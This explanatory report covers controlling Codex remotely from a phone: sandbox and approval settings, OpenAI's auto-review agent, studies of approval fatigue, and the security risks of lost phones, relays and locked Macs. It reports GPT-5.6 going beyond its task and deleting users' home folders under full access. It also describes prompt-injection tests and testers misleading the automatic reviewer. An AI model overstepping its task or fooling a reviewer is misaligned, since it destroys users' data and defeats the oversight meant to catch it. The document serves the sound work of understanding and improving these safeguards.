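Approving a command usually lets Codex run it on the host with access that the sandbox would otherwise block, such as an internet connection. The command uses the host's files and credentials, not the phone's. Depending on the option the user chooses, the approval can cover one command, the rest of the session, or every future command that starts with the same words.

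### The sandbox and the approval policy

The sandbox and the approval policy together determine whether Codex asks for approval. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the sandbox's limits apply to any program that Codex starts, including Git, package managers and test runners. Codex therefore can't get around a block on internet access by connecting from a test script. The host's operating system enforces the limits, so they don't depend on the model's behavior.

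The common sandbox modes are:

- `read-only`: Codex can look at files, but it needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- `workspace-write`: Codex can edit files and run routine commands inside the project folder. Its commands can't use the internet unless the user turns that on.
- `danger-full-access`: Codex has no sandbox limits on files or the network.

The common approval policies are:

- `untrusted`: Codex asks before running anything outside a set of commands known to be safe.
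- `on-request`: Codex asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox.
- `never`: Codex doesn't ask.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` for a folder under version control, where a system such as Git keeps the project's history. For other folders it recommends `read-only`, which makes sense because a bad edit is harder to reverse there.

The effect of the `never` policy depends on the sandbox. With `workspace-write`, Codex can't ask to leave the project folder or use the internet, so a command that needs either one fails, and Codex does what it can without that access. With `danger-full-access`, Codex can do almost anything without asking.

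Even in `workspace-write`, a few folders inside the project stay read-only, most importantly `.git`, which holds the project's history. Codex can search the web by default even when its commands have no internet access, because it searches an index of pages that OpenAI has already collected.

The older sandbox modes mostly restrict writing and network access. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta in July 2026, that lets users set each path to read, write or deny. A user could let Codex edit a project but stop its commands from reading the `.env` files where programmers often keep passwords.

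By September 2026 the ChatGPT desktop app offered three modes, "Ask for approval", "Approve for me" (auto-review) and "Full access", according to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide. "Ask for approval" is always available and corresponds to `workspace-write` with `on-request`. Users must enable the other two in the app's settings before they can pick them from the menu.

### The possible answers

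*Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) shows a request from a code editor to run `pnpm test`, which runs a project's tests. The user can choose "no", "yes", or a "yes" that also lets later commands starting with `pnpm test` run without another request.

OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the documentation for programs that connect to Codex, lists five possible answers to a command request:

- Accept the command once.
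- Accept it for the session.
- Accept it and save a rule for similar commands.
- Decline it.
- Cancel, which presumably also stops the current turn.

Requests to change a file offer the same answers, except for the rule. A request can also specify which answers are available, so a phone may not show all five. OpenAI's *Codex app features* advises choosing the narrowest permission when in doubt.

A saved rule deserves the most care because it also applies in later sessions. A programmer who accepts one from a phone may later forget it, but matching commands will still run outside the sandbox without an approval request. OpenAI tells users to check the suggested prefix, the opening words that a command must match. The prefix `pnpm test` is fairly narrow, but `python` covers almost any Python program.

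*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had made this mistake by allowing every command beginning with `python`. One person's settings let Codex start another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approval requests.

Rules can also make Codex stricter. A user can require Codex to ask for approval before every `git push`, for instance, or forbid a command altogether. If several rules match a command, Codex applies the strictest.

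### The settings-page bug, step by step

Suppose the programmer is on a bus and Codex is fixing the settings-page bug on a laptop at home. The project uses Git, the laptop has the default settings, and the existing tests don't need the internet.

Codex searches the code behind the Save button, adds the missing line and runs the tests. No approval request appears, because all of this happens inside the project folder. The phone shows the progress and the test output. The programmer can send a correction but doesn't have to do anything.

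Codex then writes a new test that needs a software package the laptop doesn't have. The sandbox blocks the download, so an approval request appears on the phone. It might show the command `npm install --save-dev test-helper` (an invented package), the folder where the command would run and a short reason. If the programmer approves, the laptop installs the package and Codex continues. Otherwise, Codex has to write the test with the tools already on the laptop or report that it couldn't.

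Approving a package installation can permit more than a download. Some packages run their own scripts during installation, and if the command runs outside the sandbox, the project-folder limit doesn't apply to them. Removing the package afterwards won't necessarily undo what the scripts did.

On a host that controls network access by destination, the request may instead show the site Codex is trying to connect to. Codex groups simultaneous requests for the same destination, so one approval can let several waiting commands proceed.

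Once the test passes, Codex tries to commit the fix. It has to ask for permission again because committing writes to the protected `.git` folder, even though the commit stays on the laptop. If the programmer approves, Codex saves the fix in the project's history, where the programmer can still undo it fairly easily. Otherwise, the edits stay in the files, uncommitted.

Finally, Codex wants to push the commit to the team's shared copy on GitHub. This needs internet access, so the phone might show `git push origin fix-alerts` for approval. If the programmer approves, the laptop sends the commit using its saved GitHub login. Colleagues can then download it, and the company's automated systems may test or even release it. If the programmer refuses, the commit stays on the laptop until someone pushes it, perhaps after reading the diff on a larger screen.

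A mistaken push is harder to undo than a mistaken commit. A later commit can reverse the code change, but it can't remove copies that other people have already downloaded. If the pushed commit contained a password, the programmer should change that password.

Even if the programmer had written "fix this and push it" at the start, Codex would still have to ask before pushing under the default settings, because an instruction in the thread doesn't change the sandbox.

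### Whose files and accounts?

Like any task sent from the phone, an approved command uses the host's files and signed-in accounts. If the laptop's GitHub account can change the company's main product, a push approved from the phone can change it too. Someone who steals the phone or the ChatGPT account could therefore cause damage on a computer they have never touched.

The host's settings also limit what a phone user can approve, and companies can impose requirements that employees can't override. Six days before the phone launch, OpenAI (2026) published its own configuration in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. It keeps Codex inside the sandbox, allows connections to expected sites, requires approval for unfamiliar ones and blocks pastebin.com, a site for sharing text. At a company with these settings, an employee couldn't unblock Pastebin by tapping "yes" on a phone.

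### Diffs, questions and desktop apps

A user who approves a finished diff is reviewing work Codex has already done. In the default mode, Codex edits the project's files before anyone reads the diff, and the edits remain even if nobody reads it. The desktop app lets the user revert individual pieces or whole files, and Git makes most mistakes at this stage easy to fix.

The diff may not show everything the task changed, though. If a test overwrote a local database that Git ignores, rejecting the diff won't restore the old data. Someone who wants to approve edits before they happen can use `read-only` mode, but will get many more approval requests.

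Answering a question about direction, such as which of two approaches to take in OpenAI's commuting example, gives Codex no new access to the computer. If the choice is wrong, the programmer mainly loses time and some of the plan's allowance, since Codex can go back and try the other approach. Any command that needs to run outside the sandbox still requires approval.

Letting Codex control a desktop app permits much more than approving a command does. The user can see what will happen when Codex asks to run `git push`, but permission to use an email program could cover reading, deleting and sending messages. OpenAI keeps app approvals separate from command approvals. Codex asks before using each app unless the user has chosen "Always allow" for it, and the user can remove apps from the list of those always allowed in the host's settings.

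File edits and terminal commands still follow the thread's sandbox settings, but a click inside an approved app can change things outside the project, so OpenAI advises users to keep tasks that involve apps narrow. Codex can't automate terminal apps, itself or the system's administrator prompts, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026). Without the terminal restriction, Codex could presumably type commands into a window outside its sandbox.

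Browser approvals also vary in scope. The Chrome plugin lets the agent work in the user's regular browser, including on sites where the user is already signed in. According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, an ordinary website approval can last for one turn or one thread. Administrators can also decide whether employees may save a permanent approval for one site, or for actions such as uploads across all sites.

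Some actions can't be undone the way a programmer can revert a bad line of code. A colleague may read an embarrassing message within seconds, for example. Since August 2026, the desktop app has been able to send Apple Messages from a Mac. By default it asks the user to approve the text and recipients first, but the user can choose to always allow sending to a particular chat. iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT can now read and send your Apple Messages on Mac* reports OpenAI's warning that always allowing a chat removes the final review.

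### Auto-review and full access

Users can avoid most approval requests by letting an AI reviewer answer them, or avoid nearly all of them by removing the sandbox. The settings would affect the bug fix as follows, assuming that the user hasn't saved any rules:

| Setting | Edit the code | Install the package | Push the commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only, with requests | Codex asks the user | Codex asks the user | Codex asks the user |
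| Ask for approval | Codex goes ahead | Codex asks the user | Codex asks the user |
| Auto-review | Codex goes ahead | The AI reviewer decides | The AI reviewer decides |
| Workspace-write, no requests | Codex goes ahead | The sandbox blocks it | The sandbox blocks it |
| Full access | Codex goes ahead | Codex goes ahead | Codex goes ahead |

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as a separate Codex agent whose only job is to decide whether an action should run. It sees the proposed action and a shortened record of the thread, including the user's messages and the output of earlier commands, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer doesn't change the sandbox, and it checks only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval.

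The reviewer looks for attempts to send private data to untrusted places, search for credentials, weaken security or destroy data. It can approve low- and medium-risk actions if its policy allows them. A high-risk action also needs enough authorisation from the user. The policy denies critical-risk actions. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

When an AI reviewer decides on approvals, the user's ordinary messages carry more weight than they do in the default mode. For example, "Push it when the tests pass" doesn't override the default sandbox, but it could lead the reviewer to approve the push.

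When the reviewer denies an action, Codex receives the reason and must find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. Its instructions forbid it from reaching the same result through a workaround. The turn ends after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews, so someone checking their phone could find that the task has stopped with no request waiting for an answer. In the terminal version, the user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and can deny it again.

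Auto-review doesn't handle requests to control a desktop app. Those still go to the user.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with auto-review than with manual approval. They illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way forward in four of the denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. With manual approval, it would have stopped for all 720. The ratio depends on the work and the sandbox settings, so other users may see a different reduction.

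The researchers also found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that OpenAI's users had approved. That is good evidence that it rarely blocks requests users would approve, but it doesn't measure safety, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

The researchers tested safety on artificial cases because dangerous actions were rare in OpenAI's own traffic. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the actions in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. It did better against prompt injection, in which text from a file or website contains instructions meant to redirect the agent, and denied 99.3% of attempts to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. When the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. The researchers say the reviewer allowed some of these added cases mostly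 because it rated them as not serious enough to deny, and that they often agreed with the rating.

These figures come from the company that makes the product and describe the April version, which used GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. More powerful models did better in the researchers' tests, so a newer reviewer may catch more. Their testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and it doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox, even harmful ones. The researchers didn't publish a comparison with people answering the same requests, so the figures don't show whether a tired programmer with a phone would do better or worse.

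Full access combines the `danger-full-access` sandbox setting with the `never` approval setting. Nobody reviews Codex's commands before they run, and the sandbox no longer limits which files they can change or which sites they can reach. Web search also switches to live pages by default. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* quotes the app's warning that full access "significantly increases the risk of data loss, leaks or unexpected behaviour". The file deletions of July 2026 made that warning more credible.

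Some protection remains with full access, because the model is still trained to follow OpenAI's policies and the operating system should still block anything the user's account can't do. But an ordinary account can delete the user's own documents, which are most people's valuable files. Separate confirmations may also be unreliable in this mode, since OpenAI acknowledges an issue in which full-access tasks may not show the request to approve an Apple message before sending it.

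Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant approval requests drive people to grant full access. Phone control could reduce that pressure by shortening the waits, or add to it if requests keep interrupting people outside work. OpenAI's published configuration rules out full access and uses auto-review instead, which seems the better choice for anyone who wants fewer interruptions on a computer they care about.

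## How well can people judge an agent's commands on a phone?

People probably don't judge an agent's commands well on a phone, because they often judge them badly even without one. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, testers using a coding agent stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. No published study appears to have tested whether a phone makes this worse. The evidence is more encouraging for using a phone to tell an agent that it has misunderstood the task or picked the wrong approach.

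### Errors and rework

On launch day, Axios warned that approving an agent's actions from a phone could lead to more errors when people are multitasking on a small screen. OpenAI argued that a quick check-in can keep a thread moving and "prevent unnecessary rework", but neither it nor Axios offered data.

Axios and OpenAI could both be right, because they had different mistakes in mind. Axios was worried about a person allowing something harmful, while OpenAI was thinking of an agent that guesses wrong and spends an hour building the wrong thing. A programmer on a bus could save that hour by picking the better of two approaches, then ten minutes later approve a command that deletes a database.

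To test Axios's claim, researchers could give the same approval requests, including a few for harmful commands, to one group of developers on phones and another on computers. They would count the harmful commands each group allowed and the safe ones it refused. Some of the phone users should sit quietly while others walk or talk to someone, so that the researchers can separate the effect of the screen from that of distraction.

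Testing OpenAI's claim would instead require measuring how much work the agent has to redo. The test should compare answering from a phone with what would usually happen without one, rather than with an immediate answer from a desk. Without a phone, the request would have waited an hour, or the developer would have turned off approval requests before leaving.

OpenAI could answer part of this question from its own records by comparing how often people refuse requests on phones and on computers, and how often they later undo what they approved. It doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

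### How people supervise agents now

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if 99 in 100 requests are harmless, a careful reader should approve about 99% of them.

But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans are easier to disagree with than commands, since a user may prefer another way of doing the job. Still, the figure shows that people read some of what an agent asks them to approve.

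Anthropic found that 62% of users had either bypassed Claude's permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

People supervise coding agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed Claude Code use by people who had signed up since September 19, 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

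Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, although people who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to reach 750 sessions. Many interruptions had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

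Watching an agent and stopping it when it goes wrong works less well from a phone than at a desk. Codex won't send an alert about a misunderstanding it hasn't detected, so someone with the phone in a pocket will see the approval requests but miss many of the moments when an experienced user would have interrupted.

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their coding agents' logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. Most of this was pushback after the agent had finished a turn, such as a correction or a report that something didn't work. An AI model labelled the data, after the researchers had compared several models with human experts.

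*SWE-chat* found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found that Claude asked more often than users interrupted. The two studies covered different users and periods, and may have counted questions differently. The volunteers in *SWE-chat* were also early adopters who work in public, so they may be more demanding than most users.

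These sessions somewhat support OpenAI's argument. If agents need frequent correction and rarely ask for it, someone who can see a result and reply from a phone may keep the agent from building on a mistake for the next hour. But the median Claude Code turn in the data lasted about 20 seconds, and nine in ten took less than a minute and a half, so most of the correcting probably happened at a keyboard, where it was easy.

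### Commands get less scrutiny than code

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its commands without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, about half of them Codex users, in August and September 2026. Of the respondents, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services, and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

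Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The sample is small, so this gap could easily be due to chance.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about accidents probably doesn't make people careless, but warnings alone seem unlikely to make them more careful.

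Developers reported all of this about themselves. The researchers also discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 survey submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly.

Commands are hard to judge partly because the text may not show their effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the approval request gave too little information; some cases involved both. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever is in the script.

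A bigger screen doesn't solve that problem, but a computer makes it easier to open the script and read it. On a phone, many people would probably ask Codex what the script does or just approve it. Codex's description can be wrong, so asking isn't a full substitute for reading the script.

Judging commands is even harder for people who don't program. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) distinguishes approval requests by how much they show. A bare "Allow this action?" leaves the user guessing, and showing the command helps technical users but typically not others. Some products also explain the risk. OpenAI now offers phone control to people who may never write code, and that explanation probably matters more to them than screen size.

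### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

For its August article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused a dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This fits older research, cited by Wu and colleagues, in which people paid less attention to a warning the more often they saw it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the same decline "approval fatigue."

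Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, Claude Code's equivalent of auto-review, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so having them review everything auto mode let through would have raised the total only from 937 to 943.

Developers might do better on their own projects, because the testers had no files of their own to lose and could finish the session fastest by clicking yes. But even the freshest testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, and developers would have to catch more than six times as many as the average tester to match auto mode, which caught 89%. Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was announcing that auto mode would become the default, and it didn't report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the experiment.

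Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

The effect of repetition should apply on phones too, because it doesn't depend on the screen. Someone who gets five requests on a phone during an afternoon out may read them more carefully than someone at a desk who has just clicked through 50. But if a busy agent sends 50 to the phone, the owner will probably tire of them too.

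### Reviewing code with half an eye

The phone also shows finished work, and people can be too easily satisfied with it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that the automatic checks missed, and sometimes visibly failed the checks. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they clicked, and physical signals such as heart rate.

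Participants readily spotted the faulty code when the checks failed, but often missed the fault and remained highly confident when they passed. Many looked for problems, but with general checks of their own that couldn't have revealed that particular fault.

This small study was done at a computer, but its result is relevant to phones. Someone reviewing the settings-page fix on a bus is likely to look first at whether the tests passed. If Codex wrote a test that checks for the word "Saved" but not whether the setting is still there after a refresh, the test can pass and reassure the reviewer even if the setting was never saved.

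The researchers had interviewed 12 regular AI users beforehand, and some described the conditions Axios had in mind. One said they became "more mindless" when rushing and scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. Another said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

The interviews are too few to show how common this is. Wu and colleagues cite broader research showing that people monitor automated systems less closely when they are busy with other tasks. That research concerns continuous monitoring, but a phone user may get a single question in the middle of a conversation. The user then has to remember what the thread was about. The minority who run several agents at once also have to remember which thread it was.

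None of these studies varied screen size, so the evidence is weakest for that part of Axios's warning, but there are good reasons to expect some effect. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% found it difficult to review large changes or changes across several files, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code. A phone shows fewer lines at a time and breaks up long ones, and comparing two files means scrolling back and forth. This hardly matters for a one-line diff, but it could make it impractical to review a 20-file change properly.

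### Illustration: a month of approval requests

The rates in this example are invented. A developer gets 50 approval requests a day, or 1,000 over 20 working days. Ten of those 1,000 commands, or 1%, would do real harm. The developer catches 80% of the harmful commands by reading each request carefully for a minute, but only 10% by glancing at it for five seconds.

The example also includes an automatic filter, which approves 950 of the 1,000 requests by itself and sends the other 50, including nine of the ten harmful ones, to the developer.

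| How the developer works | Requests to answer | Harmful commands stopped | Harmful commands that run | Time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glances at every request | 1,000 | 1 | 9 | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| Reads every request carefully | 1,000 | 8 | 2 | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Uses the filter and reads carefully | 50 | About 7 | About 3 | 50 minutes |
| Uses the filter and glances | 50 | About 1 | About 9 | 4 minutes |

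The fewest harmful commands run when the developer reads every request carefully, but that takes 50 minutes a day, and few people would keep it up. If the developer reads the first ten requests each day and glances at the other 40, between seven and eight harmful commands still run.

With the filter, careful reading is almost as effective as without it and takes a twentieth of the time. It's also easier to stay alert, because nearly one request in five is harmful instead of one in a hundred. But if the developer only glances at the requests, about nine harmful commands still run, the same as without the filter.

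Auto-review avoids this problem because it denies requests itself. If the filter in the example blocked its 50 requests, it would let one harmful command run and block 41 harmless ones.

Harmful commands probably make up less than 1% of requests in ordinary work. In the earlier OpenAI example, the automatic reviewer denied seven of 720 requests, about 1%, but the denied actions wouldn't necessarily have done harm. At a rate of 0.1%, the developer would face one harmful command a month, and after weeks of harmless requests would have even less reason to keep reading them.

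Using a phone could make people worse at catching harmful commands in two ways. Without the filter, if the small screen lowered the catch rate for careful reading from 80% to 60%, four harmful commands a month would run instead of two. If being out and about led a careful reader to only glance at commands, nine would run. These numbers depend on the invented rates, but the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment also suggests that attention matters a great deal.

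### When asking less is safer

An agent that asks less often can therefore be safer, provided that something else checks its actions. Trębacz and colleagues say that frequent approval requests push people into giving full access, and that tired reviewers approve commands they don't fully understand. Willison, who works for neither company, agreed that automatic review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but noted that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

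The companies' figures may overstate how well their reviewers perform. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports tests in which automatic approvers that read only the text of a command prevented little of the harm, while one with access to the command's effects prevented much more.

In July 2026, three developers using Codex with no check on the agent reported that OpenAI's new flagship model had gone beyond its assigned work and destroyed data (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*). One said the damage began after the model had finished the task. OpenAI had documented related behaviour in tests before releasing the model.

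OpenAI investigated a handful of reports of deletions. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said the deletions most commonly happened when full access was on and neither the sandbox nor auto-review was in place (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to redefine `$HOME`, which normally stands for the folder containing a user's documents and settings, to point to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

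According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI said the deletions were extremely rare but shouldn't happen even with full access. It promised extra safeguards and began steering users towards safer settings.

A handful of reports can't show how much riskier full access is, especially when the number of people using each setting is unknown. But the way the deletion happened makes the link to full access convincing. Under the default settings, the sandbox would have blocked most of the deletion because it reached outside the project folder. Codex might then have asked to run the command outside the sandbox, and someone glancing at a phone could have approved it because clearing a temporary folder is routine. But they would have had a chance to stop it, which people with full access didn't have.

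Fewer approval requests help when the sandbox stays on and a competent reviewer handles the rest, but full access provides neither a sandbox nor a reviewer. If some of the affected users turned it on because they were tired of approval requests, having too many of them may have contributed to the deletions.

### What to decide on a phone

Questions about direction suit a phone best. When Codex asks which of two approaches to take, the choice usually fits on the screen, and a wrong answer wastes time without losing data. These are also the decisions developers most often want a say in. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. More than half wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

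Stopping the agent or refusing a request is also fairly safe from anywhere, because at worst the work waits or Codex has to try something else. Approving a command is reasonable if it is short, the developer understands all of it and its effects are easy to undo, as with committing a small fix.

Developers should wait until they're at a computer to approve some commands, even if Codex sits idle for an hour, including those that delete data outside the project, use passwords or run a script the developer hasn't read. They should also wait to approve saved rules, which apply to later commands too. Even while promoting auto mode, Anthropic recommended that people themselves review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

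Large diffs also need a full-size screen. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner on the commits in their data and found that those written almost entirely by agents introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as those written by people. The scan can't show whether closer reading would have caught them, but the higher rate is a good reason to read agents' code before other people use it.

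In the settings-page example, the programmer on the bus can tell Codex which fix to try and let it commit the result on the laptop. They can leave the push to GitHub until they have read the diff at a desk.

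## What are the security risks of controlling a computer through ChatGPT?

The biggest risk is that someone holding an unlocked, paired phone can use Codex on the host much as the owner would, with access to the owner's files, credentials and signed-in websites. A stolen ChatGPT password should be less dangerous by itself, because controlling a host also requires pairing. OpenAI's relay prevents strangers on the internet from reaching the host, but OpenAI doesn't claim end-to-end encryption between phone and host in its guide to the feature.

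### A lost or unlocked phone

Suppose the programmer fixing the settings page leaves an unlocked phone on a café table. The laptop at home is awake and signed in to GitHub and a company bug tracker. Whoever picks up the phone can read the threads, start new tasks and ask Codex to open other files. If Codex can use the laptop's browser, websites may treat its clicks and form submissions as coming from the programmer's account, as OpenAI's *Computer Use* warns.

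If someone steals the phone, the host's sandbox still applies, but approval requests give little protection because they go to the phone, where the thief can approve them. Auto-review may not help much either, because the reviewer treats messages in the thread as the user's wishes and has no obvious way to detect that someone else is typing. Company rules give better protection, since nobody can override them from the phone.

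The phone's own lock is the main defence. Ricouard (2026) writes in *Mastering Codex Remote for engineering*, a post on OpenAI's developer blog, that iPhone users can also protect Codex separately with Face ID or the device passcode. This would stop the person in the café, but it would do less against a thief who had watched the owner type the passcode.

mcp.directory's *Codex Remote* explains that the owner can also revoke the phone's access under Settings and Connections on the host. The engineer's notes in Navigara show that Codex gained commands on June 3, 2026 for listing controlling devices and revoking their access. Revocation goes through OpenAI's servers, so it should work even if the lost phone is switched off. The list shows when each device was last seen, but not its location.

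Someone who loses a phone on a trip may be far from the host computer and its settings. A person at home can cut off remote access by putting the computer to sleep. Signing out of the host is only a temporary fix, because the phone stays paired. Each pairing now covers one phone and one host, so the owner of a phone that controls three hosts probably has to remove it from three lists.

Revoking access locks the thief out but doesn't undo what they have already done. If Codex displayed a password on the phone, the owner needs to change it.

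### A stolen ChatGPT account

A thief who signs in to someone's ChatGPT account can read their chats and may be able to start cloud tasks. This was already true before May 2026, but now the account's security also helps protect a computer.

To pair a new phone, the thief would need access to the account and a code from the host. They would also have to pass any extra login check, such as a one-time code or a passkey. OpenAI asks for these checks only if the account or workspace requires them, so a personal account with just a password doesn't have this protection.

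OpenAI didn't specify how much a thief could read by signing in on a new device without pairing it. Its launch post said the relay would keep session state and context synced "anywhere you're signed in with ChatGPT", which could include code and terminal output.

It is also unclear whether controlling a host from another computer requires a QR code. The late-May guide doesn't mention one when it describes adding a host from a second desktop app, although the host must have "Allow other devices to connect" switched on. The stricter pairing rules of June may have changed this. People who don't use remote control can leave that setting off to prevent such connections.

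OpenAI also offers optional, stronger protections against account takeover, which cover Codex, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*. They are meant for journalists, elected officials and political dissidents, among others, but a developer whose account can control a work laptop also has good reason to enrol.

### A compromised host

Malicious software on the host can usually read whatever the user can read, with or without a paired phone. Codex's sandbox doesn't prevent this, because it restricts only the programs that Codex starts.

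Controlling the computer from a phone makes the problem worse. The phone displays what the host sends it, so a compromised host could show a harmless diff while the real files contain something else. The owner is away from the computer and can't easily check.

One compromised host can also give an attacker access to others. OpenAI's guide says a device can accept remote control and control another device at the same time. A programmer's laptop might therefore have access to an office computer, plus several company servers over SSH. For SSH, OpenAI recommends accounts with only the permissions they need. However, the rented DigitalOcean machines that Codex can set up initially run as root, the administrator account with full control of the machine. Vaughan's *Codex Remote from Beta to GA* recommends creating an ordinary user for serious work.

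A separate always-on computer with few files and logins would limit the damage in all of these cases, because a thief with the phone would find much less on that computer.

### What the relay protects and what OpenAI can see

The relay means the owner doesn't have to open the host to the internet, but it doesn't protect the host from a phone already authorized to control it.

The type of encryption determines who can read the messages in transit. Ordinary web encryption, called TLS, separately protects the connection between the phone and the relay and the one between the relay and the host. Someone spying on the café's Wi-Fi can't read the messages, but the relay can decrypt them. With end-to-end encryption, only the phone and the host would have the keys, so the relay would forward the messages without being able to decrypt them.

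Vaughan's blog gives three incompatible accounts of how the phone connection is encrypted. *Codex Mobile* (Vaughan, 2026), published the day after the launch, describes end-to-end encryption with AES-256-GCM. A July 10 article shows ordinary TLS on both sides of the relay. *Codex Remote from Beta to GA* reports end-to-end encryption using the Noise protocol and concludes that OpenAI's relay can't read prompts, diffs or approvals. Its source for that conclusion is an earlier post on the same blog.

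Codex does use Noise, a framework for building encrypted connections, but OpenAI's code uses it for a different connection. On June 15, 2026, OpenAI made Noise the default for "every remote orchestrator-to-executor connection". The orchestrator is the part of Codex that directs the work, and the executor is a program that runs its commands on another machine. The executor creates a cryptographic identity when it starts and registers its public key. The orchestrator's side creates a new identity for each connection, and the executor accepts commands only after validating that identity.

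*Noise Protocol Relay Channels in Codex CLI v0.141* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the change reached users on June 18 in version 0.141.0 and says it also covers phones. OpenAI's description doesn't mention phones. The engineer's notes in Navigara also mention Noise only for the executor, and they describe a websocket and short-lived tokens for remote control.

OpenAI's code shows that remote executors use Noise encryption from June 2026, but it does not show that the phone does. It is safer to assume that the relay can read traffic between the phone and the computer.

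End-to-end encryption wouldn't hide the work from OpenAI, because the model has to process the prompts, code and test results. It would mainly protect against someone who broke into the relay, who might otherwise read the traffic or, worse, send false instructions and approvals to hosts. OpenAI's guide doesn't explain how a host checks that an approval really came from the paired phone.

OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* says OpenAI may use conversations on Plus and Pro to improve its models unless the user turns this off. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from Business, Enterprise and Edu customers. The user's data settings also cover the screenshots Codex takes while operating applications, which could show an open private message. OpenAI advises closing sensitive apps that the task doesn't need.

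The relay could also stop working. Vaughan says new phone connections would then fail, while existing SSH sessions would continue. The owner might be unable to stop a task that was going wrong. With the default settings, Codex would still wait at its next approval request, but with full access it could carry on.

### Letting Codex use a locked Mac

A locked Mac normally blocks access to its apps. Since May 21, 2026, users have been able to make an exception for Codex, so that a task sent from a phone can operate apps while the owner is away. The feature is off by default. At launch, Codex couldn't operate Mac apps at all in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland.

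When the user turns on locked use, Codex installs a plug-in that takes part in the Mac's unlocking process. After that, a task from the phone goes like this:

1. Codex needs an app on the locked Mac and asks to unlock it.
2. Codex checks that the request belongs to an active, trusted task. This authorisation lasts only a short time and covers only that attempt.
3. If the check succeeds, Codex temporarily unlocks the Mac and covers every display, so that people nearby can't see the desktop.
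4. If anyone touches the keyboard, mouse or trackpad, Codex locks the Mac again. It can't unlock the Mac automatically until the owner has unlocked it by hand.

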